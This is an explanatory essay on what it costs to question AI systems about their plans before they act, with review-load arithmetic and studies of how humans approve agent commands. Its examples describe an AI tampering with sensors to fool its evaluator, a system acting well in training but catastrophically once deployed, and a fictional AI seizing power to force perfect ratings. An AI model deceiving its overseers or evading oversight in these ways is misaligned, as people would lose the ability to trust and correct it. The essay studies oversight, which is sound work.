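# The cost and competitiveness of questioning AI systems about their plans

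## Questioning an AI about its plans, and what it means for that to be competitive

Questioning an AI about its plans is a proposed method of human oversight. An AI system proposes a plan, or sequence of actions, and before the system acts, a person asks it what would happen if it carried out the plan. The system answers from its own forecast of the consequences. The person approves the plan if the predicted consequences are acceptable and blocks it otherwise. The method suits systems whose plans people cannot judge by reading them, because the plans are very long or rely on science and engineering that the reader doesn't know.

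*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the idea in detail. It was the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. ARC presented it as work on the open problem of how to train a model to answer honestly even about matters its trainers cannot check. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

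Even if somebody finds a way to get AI systems to answer honestly about their plans, it will be of little use if questioning them takes too much time or money for anyone to do it. AI systems can produce plans much faster than people can ask about them, and a developer whose system waits for a person may lose customers to one whose system doesn't.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building is full of sensors and of actuators, the parts that a computer can move. Its owner can see the diamond through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever burglar, so an AI works them instead. It chooses what to do like this:

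1. A search procedure puts forward a candidate sequence of actions. In the simplest version it tries every possible sequence in turn.
2. A model called the predictor takes the candidate, together with the camera footage so far, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries the sequence out.
3. An evaluator scores the forecast footage. People supply the standard: they mark which examples of predicted footage look good, and a model learns to copy their judgements.
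4. The vault carries out the sequence with the best score.

People judge the footage rather than the actions because many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces footage just as reassuring as one that keeps the diamond safe. A powerful search may well find such sequences, since the scoring doesn't penalize them.

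Yet the predictor must contain the missing information in some form. Once the camera has stopped showing the room, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its calculations reflect what happened to the camera. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and stick to cases where there is little room for dispute.

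The proposed remedy is a second branch on the same network, called the reporter. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is happening, and turns the result into answers in ordinary language. A reporter is truthful if its answers match the predictor's knowledge of the situation. The person asking the questions, called the reviewer, can then ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful reporter answers yes if the sequence really protects the diamond and no if it ends with a fake on the pedestal, however good the footage looks.

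### Why the asking can be cheap

The reviewer in this story learns very little, which keeps the cost down. If the answer is no, the plan is unacceptable, and the reviewer doesn't need to find out whether it involves a fake diamond, a hacked camera or some property of transistors that no physicist has discovered.

Reading the plan itself would take more work as its steps became more numerous and ingenious. Past some point no amount of work would be enough, because the plan would depend on things that no person understands. The question about the diamond is the same whether the plan has ten steps or ten million, so the reviewer's effort grows with the number of questions, not with the complexity of the plan.

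Adding cameras, or having people watch the footage more closely, has no such advantage. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A more capable planner can get around more cameras, so the owner would have to keep buying them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

A diamond is unusually easy to ask about, though. Suppose an AI system looks after people, and the predicted footage shows them living ordinary lives. The same report lists ways that footage could mislead. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be trained actors, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. A reviewer who asked about each possibility separately would never finish. The reviewer wants a broader question, roughly whether things look normal for the normal reasons, and a reporter that can tell the expected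 story apart from all the others.

Some questions also lead to more questions. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why it has the properties of a strawberry. If it came from a plant, the reviewer can ask the same about the plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. A reviewer could manage this conversation about one strawberry, but not about every item in a warehouse.

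Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that plain questions about familiar things are enough for using very powerful AI safely. Their example is a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania. People may be unable to understand how the factory works, but they can understand the question of whether it is making drones that will kill everyone. Christiano and colleagues argue that decisions about the distant future can wait, as long as the AI keeps people safe and leaves them free to make those decisions later. They accept that events the reviewer could not think to ask about will go unexamined. This limitation seems hard to avoid for any method that doesn't require the reviewer to understand the plan.

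The costs discussed so far are for questioning an AI about one plan. Because the SmartVault commits to all its actions at once and then observes the results, it is easy to overlook how many plans there might be. A realistic system would act, observe and plan again, as a footnote in the report notes, and there would be questions to ask about each new plan.

### What the answers may cost

Christiano and colleagues measure the cost of a safety method against an unaligned benchmark, the AI that a developer would build if it ignored safety. In their comic example, the benchmark is Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes and receiving a score out of ten for each. Cakey becomes very intelligent, launches a coup and forces humanity to rate all its cakes as tens forever. A safe AI has to bake about as well as Cakey for about the same money, or somebody will be tempted to build Cakey.

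More exactly, the benchmark consists of a network architecture, a loss function (a measure of error, which training tries to make small) and an algorithm that adjusts the network to reduce the loss. A solution has to supply a modified architecture and a way to train it. The modified model takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as the benchmark, and after producing them it can also answer a question in ordinary language. The report sets these limits on its cost:

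- Training the modified model takes a similar amount of computation to training the benchmark.
- The trained model runs in a similar time.
- When the model receives no question, its loss is similar, so it does the original job about as well.

The remaining condition, which they call the most important, is honesty. The model must not give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one.

Christiano and colleagues don't put a number on "similar". Elsewhere they ask for only a small amount of extra computation, and they would like that amount to grow more slowly than the compute needed for the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 5 more, which is 5% extra. If the reporter's compute grows with the square root of the benchmark's, a benchmark that takes 10,000 units needs a reporter that takes 50, which is only 0.5% extra. Leaving the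 reporter out would therefore save a smaller share of the compute as models get bigger. One complication is that a realistic vault would contain several learned models, such as one to guide the search, and Christiano and colleagues would in practice want honest answers from each of them.

The limits are strict enough to rule out some strategies. One strategy in the report uses AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned, so that people can label harder cases correctly. But these assistants might need far more computation than the predictor did. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. Training the second model might take much more computation. A strategy that works only with that much extra computation doesn't count as a solution by the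 report's standard.

But these limits all apply only to the machine, and the condition on performance is explicitly about a model that receives no question. A developer could satisfy every limit and still face an unlimited bill for the people who think of questions, read answers and make decisions, as well as unlimited delays while plans wait. Leaving these out was reasonable for researchers who were trying to work out how to train an honest reporter.

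A reporter that adds little to the cost of a model can still make a job much slower. Suppose a reporter adds 1% to the cost of training and running a model and answers within a second. If a plan takes one minute to carry out and a reviewer first spends ten minutes on the answers, the job takes eleven times as long as it would with the unaligned benchmark. Making the reporter cheaper would do almost nothing to reduce that delay.

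### The alignment tax and two kinds of competitiveness

Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system its alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, counts extra developer time, extra computation and lost performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the opposite extreme, aligning the system would remove all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

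According to Christiano, developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. A reporter that needs few extra resources is a way to reduce it, and the hope is that if the tax were small enough, developers would have less need to agree among themselves to accept it.

Whether a reviewer's time is part of the tax depends on the definition. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post that accompanied the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as the extra technical cost of safety. Read strictly, that would leave out salaries. The wider definition fits questioning better, because a plan that waits for approval finishes late, and a customer will see that as worse performance whatever the cause.

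The tax also falls at different times, so Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split competitiveness into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing the whole lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. He insisted that a proposal needs to be competitive as well as safe, since doing nothing is quite safe but doesn't help anyone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same distinction but calls the training side "implementation competitiveness".

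ARC's limit on training computation is a requirement of training competitiveness. Its limits on running time and loss are requirements of performance competitiveness, but they apply to a system that nobody is questioning. A system that meets them could still be uncompetitive when it is questioned constantly.

One of the eleven proposals that Hubinger examined comes close to questioning. In microscope AI, a developer trains a predictive model, inspects its internals to find out what it has learned, and leaves the decisions to people. He thought developers could probably train powerful predictors competitively, but he was less sure about extracting what the predictors had learned. Performance was perhaps the most uncertain part, and it depends on what people want AI for. If they mainly want a small number of high-quality decisions, such as those of a chief executive or a researcher, then keeping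 a human in the loop is probably fairly cheap. Human decisions may even be worth more, because other people find it easier to negotiate with a human. Microscope AI doesn't help if people want so many low-level decisions that hiring humans to make them would cost too much.

That was his informed guess in 2020, without measurements to support it. The reasoning still applies to a reviewer with a truthful reporter, because the reporter improves what the reviewer knows about each decision but doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

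### Questions during training and questions before each action

Reviewers can ask their questions while labeling data to train a system, or they can question the finished system before it acts. The SmartVault blurs this distinction because its search considers many action sequences before the vault does anything. However, no person reviews each sequence. The trained evaluator scores them, using what it learned from data that people supplied earlier.

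ARC intends to use the answers in training. Replying to a forum question, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, Christiano wrote that ARC hopes to train AI systems according to how much people like the actions the systems propose. He said that when people know everything the model knows, this is just reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's ratings. When the model knows more, the reporter's answers would give people the facts they need before they rate an action. He said the same difficulty arises in the SmartVault design, with its evaluator and search.

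Questioning an AI during training takes a fixed amount of reviewer time. If a developer needs 100,000 ratings and each takes five minutes, reviewers will spend about 8,300 hours, even if the finished system later carries out a billion plans. Customers don't have to wait for these reviews, but the work can still be a heavy burden, and it counts against training competitiveness. Hubinger made a similar point about a different proposal, in which an overseer's checks form part of the training signal. He said the method could require much more oversight in total, which could make training harder.

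Questioning an AI system before each action takes time and resources for as long as the system operates. The total grows with every plan the system produces, and the questions delay each plan. This makes the system less performance-competitive and causes most of the difficulty in keeping pace with competing systems.

Asking only during training would be convenient but could miss some dangerous systems, a problem that Christiano and colleagues raise against their own scheme. Even if every step of training went perfectly, the resulting system might behave well in training and catastrophically once deployed, for example because it sought high scores only as a means to some other end. Such a system would also earn good ratings, so good ratings cannot rule it out. Asking about the actual plan before it runs could expose the system, as long as the reporter is truthful and the reviewer asks about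 the right thing. The value of this extra protection depends on how likely such systems are, and researchers disagree widely about that.

### Evidence from today's agents

No developer has deployed an AI system with a reporter that anyone has shown to be truthful, and the general state of alignment research gives no reason to expect one soon. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, included the phrase "Alignment is not on track" in the title of its June issue. The issue said that alignment techniques need to improve before anyone can be confident about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

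People already supervise AI agents by approving commands, or by reading summaries and stepping in when something looks wrong. Researchers can use records of this work to measure the burden of asking, including how often requests arrive, how long people spend on them and how well their attention holds up. They cannot use these records to measure how much harm truthful answers would prevent, because today's reviewers judge from the commands themselves or from the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

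Even on the asking side, the figures could be too high or too low. They may be too high if reviewers don't trust a description and spend ten minutes on checks that a truthful reporter would make unnecessary. But some reviewers may have given up checking and approve in one second a plan that deserved several questions, which would make the figures too low.

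## How much reviewer time it takes to question every plan

The staff that a developer needs to question every plan depends on how many plans arrive, how many questions each one gets and how long a reviewer spends on each answer. Multiplying these numbers gives the review load, the reviewer time needed for each hour that the AI runs:

review load = plans per hour × questions per plan × seconds per answer

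The seconds counted here are those the reviewer spends asking the question, reading the answer and deciding whether it is acceptable, so a faster reporter doesn't reduce them.

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each proposes 30 plans an hour. A reviewer asks 3 questions about each plan and spends 10 seconds on each answer. Each hour, that makes 3,000 plans and 9,000 answers, which take 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, to review. Twenty-five reviewers could keep up only if nobody paused and plans arrived at an even rate. If the company keeps its reviewers busy 80% of the time, it needs 25 ÷ 0.8, or about 32, on duty at once. A week has 168 hours, so reviewing the 100 agents around the clock would take about 135 people working 40-hour weeks.

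Each agent proposes a plan every two minutes and each plan takes half a minute to review, so an hour of agent work needs 15 minutes of review, however many agents the company runs. If a new model does the same work ten times as fast and reviewers don't speed up, each agent needs two and a half reviewers.

Ten seconds is also fairly optimistic. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 40 words in that time, with none left to think about them. That may be enough for "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", but some answers will lead to more questions. If one plan in ten needs an extra five minutes, those 300 plans add another 25 reviewer-hours, doubling the total. This estimate also assumes that a reviewer gives the thousandth answer the same attention as the first, which is doubtful.

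The least certain number is probably the 30 plans an hour, because it depends on how much work a plan covers. Anthropic has published figures on the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is the work the agent does before handing back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Most turns must have been shorter, perhaps much shorter, so two minutes per plan is not absurd for agents of that period. But the longest turns were getting longer quickly, and the figures are now almost a year old.

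At the other end of the range, Blahunka (2026) timed a night's work second by second in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*. His agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. For each feature, one agent wrote a plan and a second agent, acting as manager, approved it, so there was about one plan every 80 minutes. A hundred agents working at this rate would propose about 75 plans an hour, and a single reviewer spending 30 seconds on each could question them all in under 40 minutes.

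So the same 100 agents need 32 reviewers or one, depending on what the company calls a plan. Longer plans need fewer reviewers, but three questions may not be enough for 80 minutes of work, especially if the agent learns things along the way that change what it should do.

### Questioning every candidate

The 3,000 plans in the example are those that agents propose to carry out. An agent that searches for its plans, as the SmartVault does, may consider and discard many more. The reviewer time needed then depends on when in this process people ask their questions.

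Suppose each agent considers 1,000 candidates for every plan it proposes. Questioning only the chosen plans still takes 25 reviewer-hours per hour. If people question all the candidates so that the answers can influence the choice, they have to cover 3 million candidates an hour, which takes 25,000 reviewer-hours per hour. With reviewers busy 80% of the time, 100 agents would need 31,250 reviewers.

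The second arrangement is reasonable because Christiano and colleagues want the answers to keep the search from selecting sequences that tamper with the camera, so the answers have to inform the choice of plan. Their trained evaluator spares people from judging every candidate, but producing the answers still takes compute. A reporter that answers 3 questions about each of 3 million candidates an hour must produce 2,500 answers a second.

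It takes less time to question the highest-scoring candidate first and move down the list after each rejection. If each candidate has the same chance *p* of passing, the reviewer will question 1/*p* candidates on average to find one to approve. The load doubles to 50 reviewer-hours if half of the candidates pass, and rises to 250 if one in ten does. These figures are slightly too high, since a reviewer can stop questioning a candidate at the first bad answer.

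*p* could be very low for the systems that people most want to question, since a more powerful search may fill the top of the list with fake diamonds. If only one top candidate in a thousand is acceptable, moving down the list takes about as much reviewer time as questioning every plan. Checking only the chosen plan takes little time when the planner mostly proposes acceptable plans. When it doesn't, the scoring has to take the answers into account, and people can't judge that many answers by hand.

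### Waiting for a reviewer

A company can have enough reviewers for an average hour and still make its agents wait, because plans arrive in bunches. Reviewers sit idle when few plans arrive, and they can't use that lost time when many arrive at once.

The simplest mathematical model of this has one reviewer, who takes plans in the order they arrive. They arrive at random times, independently of each other. The length of a review is random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The mean time between a plan's arrival and the decision on it is then

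mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of plans the reviewer could handle in an hour without a break, and arrivals is the number that come in.

To derive the formula, let *s* be the mean length of a review in hours, λ the number of plans that arrive per hour and *W* the mean number of hours from arrival to decision. If λ plans arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours, there are λ*W* plans in the system on average. A new plan therefore has an average of λ*W* plans ahead of it, each of which needs another *s* hours on average. This includes the plan already under review, because with an exponential distribution the expected time left doesn't depend on the time already spent. The new plan then needs its own review, so *W* = λ*Ws* + *s*. Rearranging gives *W* = 1/(1/*s* − λ), where 1/*s* is the capacity.

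If a review takes 30 seconds, the capacity is 120 plans an hour, and the delays look like this:

| Plans arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 96 | 80% | 2.5 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |

Five more plans an hour are enough to turn a ten-minute delay into an hour. At 120 plans an hour, the reviewer's nominal capacity, the queue never settles. This is the reason to plan for reviewers to be busy 80% of the time rather than 100%. In this model, about one plan in twenty takes more than three times the mean, which is more than 15 minutes at 90% load.

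Delays add up when each plan depends on the result of the last. A job of 20 such plans, each needing two minutes to carry out, takes 40 minutes without review, an hour with a reviewer at 50% load, and four hours with a reviewer at 95% load.

A large team has much shorter waits if it shares one queue. For the 32 reviewers in the example, the standard formula for a shared queue gives a mean wait of about half a second before a review starts, and only about one plan in eight waits at all. Even with 26 reviewers, each busy 96% of the time, the mean wait is only about 24 seconds. But a shared queue works only if any reviewer can judge any plan, which is plausible for a question about a diamond but less so for one about somebody's half-finished database. If each of the 32 reviewers instead handles the plans of about three particular agents, the mean time to a decision rises back above two minutes.

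Hiring more people can eliminate the queue, but the review itself still takes time. Three questions take one reviewer 30 seconds. Three reviewers could take one question each and finish in 10 seconds, but this saves no labor and is about as fast as extra reviewers can make it. An action that must happen within five seconds cannot wait for a person to read about it. If a burglar needs 20 seconds to reach the pedestal, the diamond can be stolen before the owner of the SmartVault has gone through all three questions. Holding a plan back until someone approves it is a safe default only when nothing bad happens in the meantime. For fast actions, people have to give approval in advance, let a machine decide, or find out afterwards.

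The queue formula overstates how long the line can get, because it assumes that plans keep arriving however many are already waiting. An agent that stops for approval proposes nothing new until it gets an answer, so the line can't grow longer than the number of agents, and a shortage of reviewers leaves agents idle instead. With 5 reviewers for the 100 agents in the example, at most 600 plans an hour get a decision. Each plan is two minutes of work, so in an hour the agents work 20 of a possible 100 agent-hours and are idle 80% of the time.

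### The load on Anthropic's own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) studied the company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. It found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, which an employee directs, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research organizations, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Anthropic also reported that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck.

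None of these agents had a truthful reporter, and employees were doing many things besides approving plans, but we can still use the ratio of agent hours to employee hours in the review-load formula. At six agent hours per employee hour, each employee's agents run for 240 hours in a 40-hour week. If those agents proposed a plan every two minutes, questioning them would take each employee an impossible 60 hours a week, or 190 in a research organization. If they proposed a plan every 80 minutes, like Blahunka's, the reviewing would take a tolerable hour and a half a week, or just under five hours in research.

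Reading everything an agent writes takes longer than either. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all their agents' output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, puts the weekly reading time at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures are calculated from the number of tokens (word fragments) the agents produced, at 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, so they leave out any time to think. For an engineer, they amount to over 6 million words a week. Asking questions clearly takes less time, since the reviewer reads three short answers instead of the thousands of words the agent wrote on the way to its plan.

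*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method behind the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours. Agent hours cover sessions that employees launched themselves, including time spent using tools and the hours of any subagents, but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week, so the true ratio is lower if Anthropic's staff work longer than that, as seems likely at such a company. The ratio also leaves out agents that run with nobody directing them, and including them would raise it.

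The 80% is harder to interpret. Park mentions the 30-minute limit only for agent hours, so the idle time probably includes hours when the person has gone home. An agent that works for three and three-quarter hours, stops at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the following morning has been idle for 80% of the session, even though no reviewer was overloaded. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, also lists agents waiting for instructions and new directions, as well as for someone to confirm a result. A truthful reporter wouldn't shorten the wait for an employee who hasn't yet decided what to ask for.

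A rival that skipped review would not save the whole 80%, because other delays would remain. Removing all the waiting from such a session would make it five times as fast at most. In Blahunka's overnight run, where another agent did the approving, the model was working only 26% of the time. He had another AI agent analyze the logs and sort the rest into categories such as tests, builds, checks in a phone simulator and idle time between messages. This was one night with one developer, and the analysis agent estimated that about 10% of the time would be in the wrong category. But it shows that an agent can spend most of a night waiting even when no person is causing the delay.

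Hochstein, who writes about software and how it fails, makes the more basic objection that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, while an agent waiting for a message uses very little computation. The wait matters only if somebody needs the result. Dominguez puts code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer at Anthropic at 5.1 times their December 2025 level, although this is the number he trusts least. If it is right, a company can make large gains even while its agents spend most of each session waiting for people. It is less clear whether such a company can beat a competitor that doesn't wait.

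All of this comes from one company, which makes the agents in question and was about to sell shares when it published the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, quotes the Yale social scientist Julián Posada making this point and adding that no outside auditor had assessed the results. The company released charts and totals but no raw data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. A company that sells agents has an obvious interest in showing that they do six times as much work as its staff. It has less interest in showing that they sit idle, though it could also use that finding to argue that only customers are holding its product back.

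Employees at Anthropic have responded to the load partly by building monitoring tools and having agents review each other's output. This is part of what they do in "meta-work" sessions, the study's term for interactive sessions spent managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions between fall 2025 and spring 2026. Hochstein mentions one agent that sorts requests from other agents.

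Reviewers badly need this sorting. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. Reviewing urgent plans first shifts the delay to plans that can wait, though it doesn't reduce the total work or, if the reviews are equally long, the average delay. A truthful reporter could help by answering a fourth question, such as what would happen if this plan waited an hour. But if a person had to ask it about all 3,000 plans, at 10 seconds an answer, that would add more than eight reviewer-hours to every hour, just to decide what to review first.

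## How well people review when requests keep coming

The staffing estimates so far assume that a reviewer with time to look at a plan will notice any problems. The closest evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running commands. Users see dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default way of approving commands in Claude Code for most of its individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command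 in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused 6 that it would have allowed, so adding them to the automated reviewer would have raised the total blocked to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point in the catch rate.

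The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same throughout.

Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, because testers who met the command early, before they had much time to get tired, also usually approved it. If every tester had done as well as they did, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it.

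Fatigue may not fully explain even the drop from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated reviewer, and it wants people to leave its agents running for hours. It reports how many dangerous commands the testers refused but not how many harmless ones, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose database is at risk would presumably review commands more carefully than someone on a vendor's test machine, although knowing they are being evaluated should also make people more careful.

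It isn't clear how many of the testers could program. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption on its chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them paid developers. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, readily accepted that constant approval prompts work badly, but he asked for independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

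Evidence from real projects is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

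I would still be surprised if better conditions turned 13.6% into anything like 89%.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

Users may well be approving requests without reviewing them carefully, but the approval rate cannot show it. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved a refusal, and 99.9% if one in a thousand did. Telling good reviewing from bad requires knowing which requests were dangerous, which is why the experiment with the planted command is much more informative than the approval rate. Users evidently can say no, since they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents.

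Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether. Developers who rely on users to review every action have to account for users who prefer not to.

People describe their own reviewing more favorably. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permission requests. These were different people from Anthropic's testers, so both results could be right, but it would be unwise to rely on the survey.

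People can recognize dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands got past players. By contrast, Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

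The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, which must account for some of the gap. Also, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while each tester saw one threat in a whole session.

### Rare things are easy to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

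WBUR (2011) reported an illustration from Wolfe that uses 20 X-rays of bags with guns or knives in them. A typical searcher in his experiments misses about four of the weapons when these X-rays are mixed with 20 of harmless bags, but eight or nine when they are mixed into a pile of 1,000. The searcher misses more because they have become used to finding nothing, not because the images are harder.

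One explanation is that people stop looking sooner. If a quick glance has been good enough for the last hundred bags, a long look at the next one seems like a waste of time. People may also want more evidence before they call something a weapon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments, people get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button and press it before they have finished looking. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" fifty times in a row could easily do the same.

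Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of disease, and it affects trained people too. In a study summarized in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers that screening misses.

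People are more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A plan that is dangerous in some new way would be among the rarest targets a reviewer could face.

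Finding a gun in an X-ray is different from judging a command, so none of these percentages carries over directly. But in both tasks, people have time to look properly and don't take it. A bag or a mammogram stays on the screen until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a permission prompt. Older vigilance research instead had people watch for brief signals that they could miss by looking away.

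Rarity probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's result. One dangerous command among 50 prompts is 2%, the same rate as in Wolfe's pile of 1,000 bags, where people missed fewer than half of the weapons. The testers missed six in seven. Wolfe's searchers knew their job was to find weapons, whereas the testers thought they were there to write software.

Telling people to try harder doesn't seem to help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many failed remedies. Researchers have made people wait before answering, filmed them while they searched, and used eye trackers to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. The low-prevalence effect persisted in every case. Results for having two people search are mixed.

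Planting some targets, which makes them less rare, does help. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the 250 real trials. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a T and told them afterwards that it had been there. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted trials contained it. So planted targets have to look like the real ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

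Planting adds work, since 50 extra trials on top of 250 is a 20% increase. In Wolfe's experiments, it also led people to report more targets that weren't there, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. For someone reviewing plans, that means blocking more good plans.

### Missing faults that are common

People also miss problems that are not rare. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic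 functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor would therefore have learned very little by asking these reviewers whether they had checked the work properly.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, but careful review plainly takes longer. In the review-load formula, doubling the time per plan doubles the number of reviewers needed.

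A visible failure may make people more attentive, but if so, the effect apparently wears off after one correct task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

Reviewing less carefully is sometimes a reasonable way to save effort. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, which works well unless the agent introduces a defect that the tests don't catch.

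### Whether fewer requests would make people safer reviewers

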